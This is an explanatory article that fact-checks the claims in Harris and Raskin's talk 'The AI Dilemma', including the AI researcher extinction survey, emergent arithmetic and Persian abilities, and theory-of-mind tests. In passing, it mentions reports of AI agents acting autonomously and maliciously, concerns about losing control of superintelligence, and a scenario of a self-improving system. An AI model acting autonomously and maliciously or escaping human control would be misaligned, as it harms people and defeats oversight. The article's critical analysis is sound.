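# Criticism of Tristan Harris's AI advocacy and the accuracy of "The AI Dilemma"

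## What "The AI Dilemma" claimed and who objected

"The AI Dilemma" is a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit. They gave it to invited audiences in early 2023, then released it as a podcast and a video. They warned that technology companies were racing to release large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the public before anyone knew what the models could do. Objections followed within weeks. Critics said that the speakers misstated a survey of AI researchers and overstated what the models had learned on their own. Many also found the talk alarmist in the same way as *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix docudrama about the harms of social media in which Harris was the leading voice.

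Harris worked on design ethics at Google and left in 2015 to campaign against products that compete for people's attention. He, Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center in 2018. Raskin also works on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication.

### From private briefings to a public video

In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Harris said the talk began with calls in January 2023 from friends working at AI labs, who told him that a jump in capabilities was coming, that governments were not ready, and that the race between the companies was out of control. He did not name the callers, so this part of the history depends on his account. At a conference around 2015, he had been frustrated that people worried about AI, which he thought was far off, while ignoring social media. After the calls, he and Raskin interviewed what he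 describes as the top 100 people in AI and built a slide presentation from what they heard.

The pair presented the slides to heads of institutions and major media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) reports that more than a hundred leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business came to the New York event. It dates the presentation to a month after a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but that can't be right, because Steven Levy's *Wired* article about the event also came out in March.

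Harris and Raskin recorded the version now in circulation on March 9, 2023, days before OpenAI released GPT-4, with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introducing them. The Center for Humane Technology released it as a podcast episode on March 24. On April 13, Harris shared the video and asked followers to "share it widely", according to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. By May 11 it had 1.6 million views on YouTube, according to *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), a follow-up episode in which the Center answered common objections.

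The talk also led to *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring Harris that reached cinemas in March 2026. Its producers have said that they chose AI as their next subject after watching "The AI Dilemma", according to *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026). Harris was still describing AI development as an arms race in October 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026).

### What a large language model is

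Understanding several of the disputed claims requires a rough idea of how large language models work. These programs are trained to predict text. Developers hide a word in a sentence, have the program predict it, and then adjust the program slightly so that the right answer becomes more likely next time. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The finished model writes a reply by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

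Training adjusts numbers that engineers call parameters or weights. The model turns the incoming words into numbers, combines them with its parameters through many rounds of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next word. Nobody types in the rules of grammar or a times table. If a model can add, it learned to because adding helped it predict text in which people had added numbers.

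A larger model has more parameters, and so more room to store patterns. Developers usually also train it on more text with more computing power, but the basic design can stay the same. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, a larger one has it, and it could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. Raskin used examples of such abilities in much of the middle of the talk.

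"Taught itself" can mean that no engineer set out to teach the skill, which is how language models acquire nearly all their abilities, or that the training text contained nothing about the skill, which would be far stranger. Raskin's own account of a model that began to answer questions in Persian fits the first meaning. He said that the model's training had included many languages, and that its developers had then trained it to answer questions only in English.

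Raskin added that since 2017 researchers have used one design, the transformer, to treat almost anything as a language, including images, sound, brain scans and DNA, so an advance in one field could carry over to the others. He and Harris called these systems "Gollems", a play on an acronym and on the golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore.

### The argument, step by step

The talk rests on three rules of technology, which Raskin stated near the start of The Singju Post's transcript. The first is that a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. His example was privacy, which the law did not need to protect until mass-produced cameras came on the market. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate, because no single player can stop it.

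Harris then applied the rules to social media, which he called humanity's "first contact" with AI, meaning the software that picks the next post or video. Companies competing for attention tuned this software to hold users longer, and he said this led to addiction, polarization, fake news and a breakdown of democracy that nobody had intended. He used the word "entanglement" to describe how, by the time people noticed, elections, journalism and teenagers' social lives all depended on the platforms, and regulation had become very hard.

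Language models were the "second contact". Harris and Raskin expected the same race, this time for intimacy with users, and wanted action before people became entangled with the technology. Most of the talk's examples were meant to show how little time there was. Harris said that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Raskin described software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio, and said that AI had begun to improve its own training data and speed up computer code. "Nukes don't make stronger nukes", he said, but AI makes stronger AI. He was still using a version of that line in *The race no one can win*, a 2026 Masters of Scale interview.

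The most concrete evidence that AI was being released carelessly was a test Raskin ran. Posing as a 13-year-old girl on Snapchat, he told the app's new chatbot about a trip out of state with a man 18 years older, and asked how to make a first sexual experience special. The chatbot mentioned safe sex and suggested candles or music.

The third rule is the one that needs evidence, since plenty of technologies have set off races without ending in tragedy. The speakers' evidence was social media, so anyone who doubts their account of social media has a reason to doubt the forecast. The claims about emergent abilities support a narrower point, that companies were releasing products they did not understand. Harris's claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from inability to control AI is not a step in the argument, because a race to release untested chatbots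 could do plenty of harm with no risk of extinction. But it was the first striking claim the audience heard, and Harris came back to it near the end.

### What the speakers asked for, and what they disclaimed

The talk's central request was modest compared with its imagery. Harris said AI safety experts had told him and Raskin that it would help most to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of language models. Research could continue. He compared the models to drugs and airplanes, whose makers must test them before the public uses them, and said companies should have to show that a model was safe. Raskin passed on two more proposals, that companies check who gets access to a new model and that they be liable if it leaks and does damage. He also wanted a televised discussion among the heads of the labs, safety experts and civic groups. Harris said he and Raskin did not know the answers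 beyond that.

Harris and Raskin anticipated the objection that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. Harris argued that unregulated deployment weakens a democracy from within, and that Chinese developers often follow American work and benefit from models that American companies release or fail to guard. Raskin cited a Facebook model that leaked online within days of its release to researchers.

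Later that month, Harris signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which The Daily Beast describes as demanding a six-month hiatus on AI development. This went further than asking for slower public release, but because Harris had supported both, critics had some excuse for conflating them.

Harris also told the audience explicitly that the talk was not about the "AGI apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Raskin sketched a scenario in which such a system improves itself and then carries out some human wish with disastrous results. He called this a real concern but said it was not their subject. Both men acknowledged that AI has large benefits. Raskin had used ChatGPT to make himself a Spanish tutor in about 15 minutes, and Harris said AI would bring medical discoveries people would never otherwise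 have.

It is debatable how much credit these disclaimers deserve. The speakers said extinction was not their subject, but they had already asked the audience whether they would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and the Center's own list of takeaways begins with the extinction statistic. Some critics, however, left out qualifications that the speakers made. Techdirt accuses the speakers of treating AI as a person and quotes Harris's explanation of the golem as proof, but it omits the start of his sentence, where he says he does not mean that the models have minds or goals of their own. The complaint still has some merit, because Harris called ChatGPT "this alien intelligence" later in the talk.

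### The claims that can be checked

Much of the talk is forecast or metaphor, so the table lists claims specific enough to compare with evidence. Theory of mind, in the fourth row, is the ability to work out what someone else believes or intends.

| Speaker | Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from inability to control AI | Survey |
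| Raskin | Models cannot do arithmetic until, at a size no one can predict, they can | Tests of models |
| Raskin | A model trained to answer questions only in English starts, at some size, to answer them in Persian | Tests of models |
| Raskin | Models went from no theory of mind in 2018 to almost a nine-year-old's level by November 2022 | Tests of models |
| Harris | Models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" | Tests of models |
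| Raskin | Forecasters expected AI to reach 52% on competition mathematics in four years; it passed 50% in under one | Forecasting contest and test scores |
| Raskin | 2023 is the year that "all content-based verification breaks" | Record of events |
| Raskin | "2024 will be the last human election" | Record of events |
| Harris | Thirty people build AI for every one who works on its safety | Count of researchers |
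| Harris | Social media caused addiction, polarization and a breakdown of democracy | Social research |

Raskin used "content-based verification" to mean trusting that people are who they look or sound like. He used "the last human election" to mean that people would still stand for office, perhaps as figureheads, but that "whoever has the greater compute power will win".

Raskin made six of the ten claims, though Harris, who is better known, tends to get the blame for all of them. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says Harris opened his March lecture with the line "What nukes are to the physical world … AI is to everything else." In the March 9 recording, Raskin delivers a version of the line well into the talk and credits it to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The article may be describing the New York event, where the order could have differed. Harris still shares responsibility for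 Raskin's claims, since he shared the stage, helped to explain several of them and promoted the video. But critics who want to show that Harris personally misreported something have the strongest case on the survey and chemistry claims.

### Who objected

Technology journalists were the first to object. Levy, who heard the talk in New York, titled his *Wired* article "How to Start an AI Panic." He agreed that companies should release AI thoughtfully but found it hard to think clearly about an apocalypse. Kara Swisher questioned Harris about the survey in an interview after the presentation.

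The most persistent critic is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote a book on the press backlash against technology companies. She wrote both of the *Techdirt* articles, which appeared in April 2023, and criticized Harris again when *The AI Doc* came out. Weiss-Blatt (2023), in *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business*, summarized her objections as monstrous images of AI, dubious survey figures and distraction from real issues. She counts deepfakes and cybersecurity among the real issues, but Harris and Raskin spent several minutes on cloned voices and on code that exploits security holes, which weakens the charge of distraction. She does not dispute the Snapchat test in either of her 2023 articles.

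AI researchers objected mainly to the numbers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check of the extinction statistic. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the researcher Tim van Erven criticized the vague scenarios in a later survey from the series that produced that statistic.

Techno-optimists, who believe that faster technological progress does far more good than harm and that nobody should slow it, disliked the talk's purpose as well as its figures. Louis Anslow, who wrote the *Daily Beast* article, compared the talk to past scares over nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Sundin signs *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* as "The Angry Optimist" and names Harris among those spreading a false claim.

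Some opposition came from people who want more regulation. Micah Sifry's newsletter essay *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* rejects the survey claim and the election forecast. Its deeper, political objection is that Harris and Raskin focus on the power of tools and neglect the corporations and states that use them.

Harris dislikes the label "doomer", which he compares to calling a nuclear safety engineer a doomer for not wanting a meltdown. In the Singju Post interview, he said that some well-informed people who claim not to worry about AI are lying and that others make their living from optimism. Weiss-Blatt makes a similar accusation against him, saying that he profits from panic. Neither accusation bears on whether the figures in the talk were right.

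## The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

Harris said the extinction statistic had surprised him. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI". He repeated the claim, then compared AI to a plane that half its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. The number matches the answers to one question in a real survey, and the main problem is what Harris left out.

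### What AI Impacts asked

Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, ran the survey between June and August 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They split these people at random between their own survey and another team's, then emailed the roughly 4,271 in their share whose addresses they could find. They received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

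To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions. Three were about catastrophe. For the oldest of these, AI Impacts asked people to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

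The other two questions were new. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, says she added them because the wording of the older question had come to seem ambiguous. Both asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but each named a different cause.

| Cause or condition in the question | Outcome | People who answered | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
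|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that outdo human workers at every task | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| "Future AI advances" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 50% (81 people) |

AI Impacts published the medians and the 48% figure. The counts of people come from Sundin, and "under half" follows from a median of 5% among 149 answers.

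Harris was using the third question, which matches his "half", his "10% or greater" and his "inability to control". Levy, who checked the figure for his *Wired* article, cites 48%, which comes from the first question. Levy's figure measures something different from Harris's, although the two are close enough that it looks like a small correction.

The median answer to the third question, about extinction from losing control of AI, was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that people may have found the more detailed story more believable. Grace adds that the middle answers lay near the divide between 5% and 10%, where a few people can shift the median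 from one to the other.

Sundin objects that Harris and others picked the question with double the risk. The median answer to that question was double, but Harris's claim was about the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more, and that share is still 48% on the first question. A better complaint is that he gave only the worried end of the range, since a quarter of respondents to the first question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

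### Few answers, or few people asked

Critics have emphasized how few people answered the question. Sundin says it had a response rate of 4%. The Daily Beast says that only 3% of the experts contacted, and 20% of the respondents, "answered the question at all". Most of the other 80% of respondents probably never saw the question, though this wording suggests that they saw it and declined to answer.

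AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods that Grace published in October 2025, says that most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. These figures are for the 2023 survey, but Grace describes the other rounds as very similar, and the 2022 report confirms that its question subsets were also random. So the relevant response rate is still about 17%, and the 162 are a small but fair sample of the 738.

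The Daily Beast also seems to have counted answers to the wrong question. Its 3% and 20% correspond to the 149 people who answered about AI advances in general. The 162 people behind Harris's figure correspond to 4% and 22%, the percentages Sundin gives.

Of the 162 people who answered that question, 81 gave a figure of 10% or more. The usual 95% margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162), or about 8 percentage points. If all 738 respondents had answered, the share would probably have been between 42% and 58%, so "about half" is a fair description.

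The 83% who never replied are a much bigger problem. If all of them would have answered below 10%, the true share of contacted authors who would answer 10% or more would be half of 17%, or about 9%. If all of them would have answered 10% or more, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is at all likely, but a bigger sample of respondents would not narrow the range. Narrowing it would take evidence about how the people who replied differ from those who didn't.

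### Were the respondents unusual?

The survey may suffer from non-response bias, because researchers who worry about AI may be keener to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this. According to its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the invitation described the topic broadly without mentioning risk, and it offered most people money, $50 in the final round.

Grace also tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Before reminders went out, every combination she tried had a response rate of 8% to 9%, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

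In the 2023 round, about 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as everyone else.

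AI Impacts did find that women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would have made the results look less alarming.

This is decent evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result. But in the FAQ, Grace defends a median of at least 5%, and Harris claimed more than that. As a rough test, suppose that a tenth of the 2022 respondents had a special interest in the subject and that all of them answered 10% or more. Without them, Harris's 50% would fall to about 44%. The true share would be as low as a quarter only if just one in five non-respondents would have answered 10% or more, compared with one in two respondents. That is possible, but AI Impacts found no gap close to that size in any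 of its checks.

Respondents and non-respondents could also differ in ways other than their interest in AI risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to the later survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. (She is not the Melanie Mitchell who fact-checked the statistic.) She suspects such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to be heard. It is unclear which way that would skew the answers.

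Harris should therefore have said "half of the researchers who answered". He should probably also have said that these researchers had published at one of two conferences, which is a fairly narrow way to define a field. Neither change would have made the statistic much less striking.

### What "10%" was a chance of

The omission of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" matters more. Someone who expected humans to survive under the permanent control of machines could have answered 10% while putting the chance of extinction near zero. Grace concedes in the FAQ that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. Harris said that humans "go extinct",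 but the survey had not measured the chance of extinction alone.

The question also had no time limit, so a respondent could have been thinking of 2040 or 2400. The survey's combined forecast put the chance of machines outperforming human workers at every task by 2059 at 50%, so many of these researchers were presumably thinking of systems several decades away. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version that asked about the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. Researchers evidently did not place all of the risk in the very distant future, though a century is still much longer than a flight.

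It is unclear how seriously to take any of these numbers, because small changes in wording can change them a great deal. In 2022, respondents asked for the year by which full machine superiority would reach a given probability produced a combined forecast of 29 years, while those asked for its probability by a given year produced a forecast of 46 years.

The FAQ also discusses a more extreme case from 2023. Karger and colleagues first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that a person who means 0.0001% would type 0 or 1 into a percentage box, not 5. That is a reasonable answer to the idea that respondents were just rounding up, but it doesn't make 5% or 10%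 a careful estimate. Grace also says that the forecasts are rough and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable.

AI Impacts' funding is a weaker ground for doubt. The worry is that funders who fear AI would like to see frightening results. In its 2022 report, AI Impacts thanks the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for encouraging the project, but says the expected money never came because FTX went bankrupt. Grace answers that this kind of survey has been easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. AI Impacts also published the questions and the anonymized answers, so anyone can judge the wording and repeat the count.

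### The airplane

The comparison with a plane makes all of these problems worse. An aircraft engineer who gives a plane a 10% chance of crashing is judging a particular machine on its next flight, using test results and accident records. AI Impacts' respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist, over an unlimited period, and many of them had no part in building the chatbots the talk was about. The Daily Beast reports that the computer scientist Noah Giansiracusa called the analogy "wildly misleading".

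Sundin compares asking today's researchers about the dangers of superhuman AI to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet, when nobody had the plane or even a blueprint for it. The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that current systems cannot make humanity lose control, but also mentions recent AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously. It quotes a description of experts' extinction estimates as "gut feeling", so the estimates still have nothing like crash data behind them.

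Still, the idea behind the analogy is sensible. If people who know a technology well cannot rule out a disaster, that is a reason to investigate before everyone depends on it, even if their numbers are guesses. Grace similarly argues in the FAQ that the survey disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Harris could have made that argument without comparing AI to a plane or suggesting that anyone had measured the risk.

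### How the wording changed

Harris and Raskin did not always present the survey the same way, but the Center for Humane Technology's podcast notes repeat the talk's version almost word for word, again without mentioning disempowerment or how many people had replied.

The most accurate version came from a journalist, NBC's Lester Holt, who interviewed Harris and Raskin about four months after ChatGPT came out. *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribes the interview. Holt told viewers that Raskin had pointed to a survey in which "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which is a fair summary of the first question. When Holt asked Raskin for his own view of the odds, Raskin said he didn't know and turned to the airplane analogy.

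Harari joined the pair for a *New York Times* op-ed, published on March 24, 2023, the same day as the podcast. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) opens with the airplane and then gives the survey result. It corrects the talk's two main faults by attributing the view to "half of those surveyed" and including "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in parentheses after "human extinction".

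But they also introduced new mistakes by writing that AI Impacts had put its questions to "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies. About 4,271 people received the survey and 738 replied, so this wording hides the low response rate. It also suggests that the figure is based on 700 people's answers, when it is based on 162. The 738 were conference authors, and AI Impacts had not selected them for being at the top of the field or for working at leading companies.

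The op-ed also dropped the phrase about inability to control AI and referred only to "future A.I. systems". That makes it a claim about the second question in the table, where the median was 5%, so fewer than half can have answered 10% or more. The share may have been only slightly below half, but the op-ed's sentence is still not accurate for any of the three questions, while the talk at least referred to the right question.

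### "Don't trust one survey"

In her interview with Harris, Swisher called the source "a non-peer reviewed survey, a single question one, with around 150 responses", according to The Daily Beast. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey."

Swisher was right that the 2022 survey had not been peer-reviewed, although a journal had published the nearly identical 2016 survey. The 2022 survey had many questions, but the statistic did come from just one. Her "around 150" is close to the 162 people who answered it. The Daily Beast gives only four words of Harris's reply, so it is unclear whether he was conceding the point or about to offer other evidence.

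The Daily Beast then accuses Harris of ignoring his own advice, because "weeks later" he co-wrote an op-ed built around the same survey. But the op-ed probably came out before Swisher challenged him. *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* (Mollman, 2023), in *Fortune*, confirms that it was published on Friday, March 24. The Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023), which re-released the Swisher interview on June 2, says that Harris had "recently" sat down with her. For The Daily Beast to be right, "recently" would have to mean more than ten weeks earlier. If the op-ed did come first, Harris was not being hypocritical, but he had already relied on one survey in a talk, a podcast and a national newspaper by the time Swisher challenged him.

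### What later surveys found

Harris's critics had a good case in 2023 that one question with 162 answers was too little evidence. Later evidence mostly supports the number. For the 2023 round, published in January 2024, AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues, instead of two, and 2,778 replied, or about 15%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 51% figure must come from the question about losing control, since that was the only one with a median of 10%.

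Harris's "half" held up in a much larger sample, but only with the wording he used. With other wordings, the share was closer to two-fifths. Non-response could still have biased the larger survey, because about 85% of the people contacted didn't reply.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each, and only 9% saw more risks. These results seem at first to contradict the "half of AI researchers" claim. The answers date from the summer of 2024, before the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The survey is no better protected against non-response bias than the one behind that claim, since Grace puts its response rate at 4%.

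The two findings are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The researchers who answered AI Impacts in 2022 were also hopeful on the whole. On average, they gave a 50% chance to good or extremely good outcomes and 31% to bad or extremely bad ones. Critics who cite researchers' optimism against Harris are answering a claim he did not make, though an audience that heard only his statistic would not have guessed that most of these researchers were optimists.

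By 2026 some people inside the leading labs were giving estimates more specific than the 2022 question had asked for. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the figure at 10% to 20%. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, refers to extinction itself and comes from someone at a company that builds the models, so it is closer to the engineer's estimate in Harris's analogy than most of the 2022 answers were. It is also one person's opinion and does not show how many AI researchers share it.

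## The tests behind the claims about what models taught themselves

The examples of emergent abilities in Harris and Raskin's talk are easier to check than guesses about the future because they rest on tests of models. Two of the four examples, arithmetic and Persian, appear in a set of charts that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses to illustrate such abilities. Harris read out a sentence from the same paper a few minutes later, so the examples almost certainly came from it.

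### Sudden arithmetic

The arithmetic chart covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose similarly at 68 billion. Raskin said the ability arrives with a "boom", which is a fair description of the chart.

He also said that the models differed only in size. That is true of GPT-3, because OpenAI trained every version on the same amount of text, but not of LaMDA. Google trained the LaMDA model that made the jump on more than twice as much text as the next size down.

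The bigger dispute is about whether the jump happened in the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued later in 2023 that researchers had created most such jumps by how they scored answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

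| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising accuracy on each part of an answer from 50% to 70% barely shows on a chart of whole answers, while an equal rise from 70% to 90% looks like the sudden arrival of a new skill. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of real answers, but they found that the formula came close to the published charts.

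"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Marking whole answers right or wrong produced the familiar jump on longer answers, but the improvement was smooth when the same answers were marked by how many symbols needed correcting. Tests with many more questions also showed that small models which had seemed to score zero were getting some answers right, more often than chance would explain.

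The same pattern appeared beyond arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for a perfect answer, and the other only when the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

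Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote in 2022 that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual progress, but they thought it was at best an incomplete explanation. On three tasks where they could give partial credit, the jump remained. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get slightly wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply to the second point, since picking an option is all-or-nothing too. When they scored LaMDA by the probability it assigned to the right option, its jumps disappeared.

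The jumps can still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one that is nearly correct, and if a dangerous task takes ten steps, a model that improves steadily at each step will still seem to become dangerous quite suddenly. But if the underlying improvement is steady, developers may be able to see the change coming. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models were improving even while their scores stayed flat, but could not use this to predict when the scores would rise sharply. When Raskin said in March 2023 that nobody could predict it, he was reporting the research as it then stood. Schaeffer and colleagues later gave developers a reason to think they could make better predictions by measuring performance on the individual steps.

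Researchers have not settled the matter since. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey of the field, cites attempts to predict the jumps with much finer measurements and to explain them by competition between circuits inside a model. A set of Stanford slides from March 2026, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, still presented the question as a disagreement between Wei and Schaeffer.

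### Persian, and the confusion with Bengali

The models in Wei and colleagues' Persian chart had learned to predict text and had no further training for the task. The researchers put two worked examples before each question, and the model had to choose the right answer. This experiment differs from Raskin's because nobody had trained the models to answer questions only in English.

Size alone was not enough, either. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did no better than guessing. PaLM, another Google model, succeeded with 62 billion, although Google had used less computing power to train it. Wei and colleagues concluded that the result required PaLM's training data as well as a model of that size, and they noted that PaLM's training data included more multilingual text than LaMDA's. Raskin's claim that "No one knows why" is therefore too strong. Nobody had a full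 explanation, but it is unsurprising that a model trained on more foreign-language text might be better at answering questions in a foreign language.

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers reported a result closer to Raskin's version. They had tuned InstructGPT almost entirely on English examples, but it could follow some instructions in other languages. Raskin may have merged the two findings.

People often confuse this claim with a separate one about Bengali. In her Techdirt critique of the talk, Weiss-Blatt tells readers not to repeat Google's claim that one of its programs learned Bengali without training, because Bengali was in the training data. She is right about Google, but Harris and Raskin didn't mention Bengali. Raskin told the audience that the model he was describing had already seen many languages, so he didn't make Google's mistake.

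### The nine-year-old

Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In a typical task, a person reads the label on a bag of popcorn, which says "chocolate", but doesn't look inside. A child who understands that other people can be wrong will say the person expects chocolate.

For *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave tasks like this to a series of models. In the first version of the paper, from February 2023, the January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of them, which Kosinski compared to the performance of a seven-year-old. The November 2022 version solved 93%, which he compared to that of a nine-year-old. Raskin reported both ages correctly a month later, but he left out the "may" in Kosinski's title and presented a score on one kind of test as a general "strategy level".

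He and Harris also agreed on stage that the ability had been publicly available for two years before anyone noticed. When Kosinski's paper appeared, the model that scored at a nine-year-old's level had been public for about two months, and the one that scored at a seven-year-old's level had been public for about a year.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman had already raised a serious objection before the recording, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (February 2023). He made small changes that should have reversed the answer, such as making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. The November 2022 model still gave the answer that she believed it held chocolate. A child who understood the task would not make that mistake, but a model that had learned the usual pattern of such stories might.

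Kosinski revised the paper several times. In March 2023 he compared the same 70% score to six-year-olds instead of seven-year-olds, which shows that these ages are loose estimates. For the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks (2024)*, he added control stories in which the person knows the truth, and reversed versions of every story. A model now had to get all eight stories in a task right. The November 2022 model's score fell from 93% to 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% and matched six-year-olds, so even a stronger model released after the talk fell short of the age Raskin had quoted.

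The drop to 20% is less severe than it looks because the scoring was again all-or-nothing. Kosinski required 16 correct responses for each task, two per story. A model that got each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 19% of the tasks. The errors probably weren't independent, since a model that always gave the false-belief answer would fail the controls every time. The score shows that the model was unreliable, but it doesn't rule out some ability.

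Newer models do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that the stronger commercial ones score at or sometimes above the human average on standard tests. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) reports adult-level results on problems with several layers, such as what one person thinks another believes about a third. "Almost a nine-year-old" overstated what models could do in 2023 but would understate the newer models' test scores. It is still unclear whether those scores reflect an ability that carries over to unfamiliar situations.

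### "Research-grade chemistry"

The chemistry claim is the weakest of the four. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris says researchers had discovered that these models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", he believed the week before, and that ChatGPT was better at it than many systems built for the purpose. He named no study, and "research-grade chemistry" could mean anything from predicting a compound's properties to planning an experiment, so there isn't much to check.

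Harris then said, without offering evidence, that anyone who wanted to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies could now do so, because "we just shipped that ability to over 100 million people". This would not follow even if ChatGPT had beaten specialist software on some chemistry test. A model that does well on such a test may still fail to give a beginner complete and correct instructions. Even with those instructions, the beginner would need the materials, the equipment and enough skill to survive the attempt.

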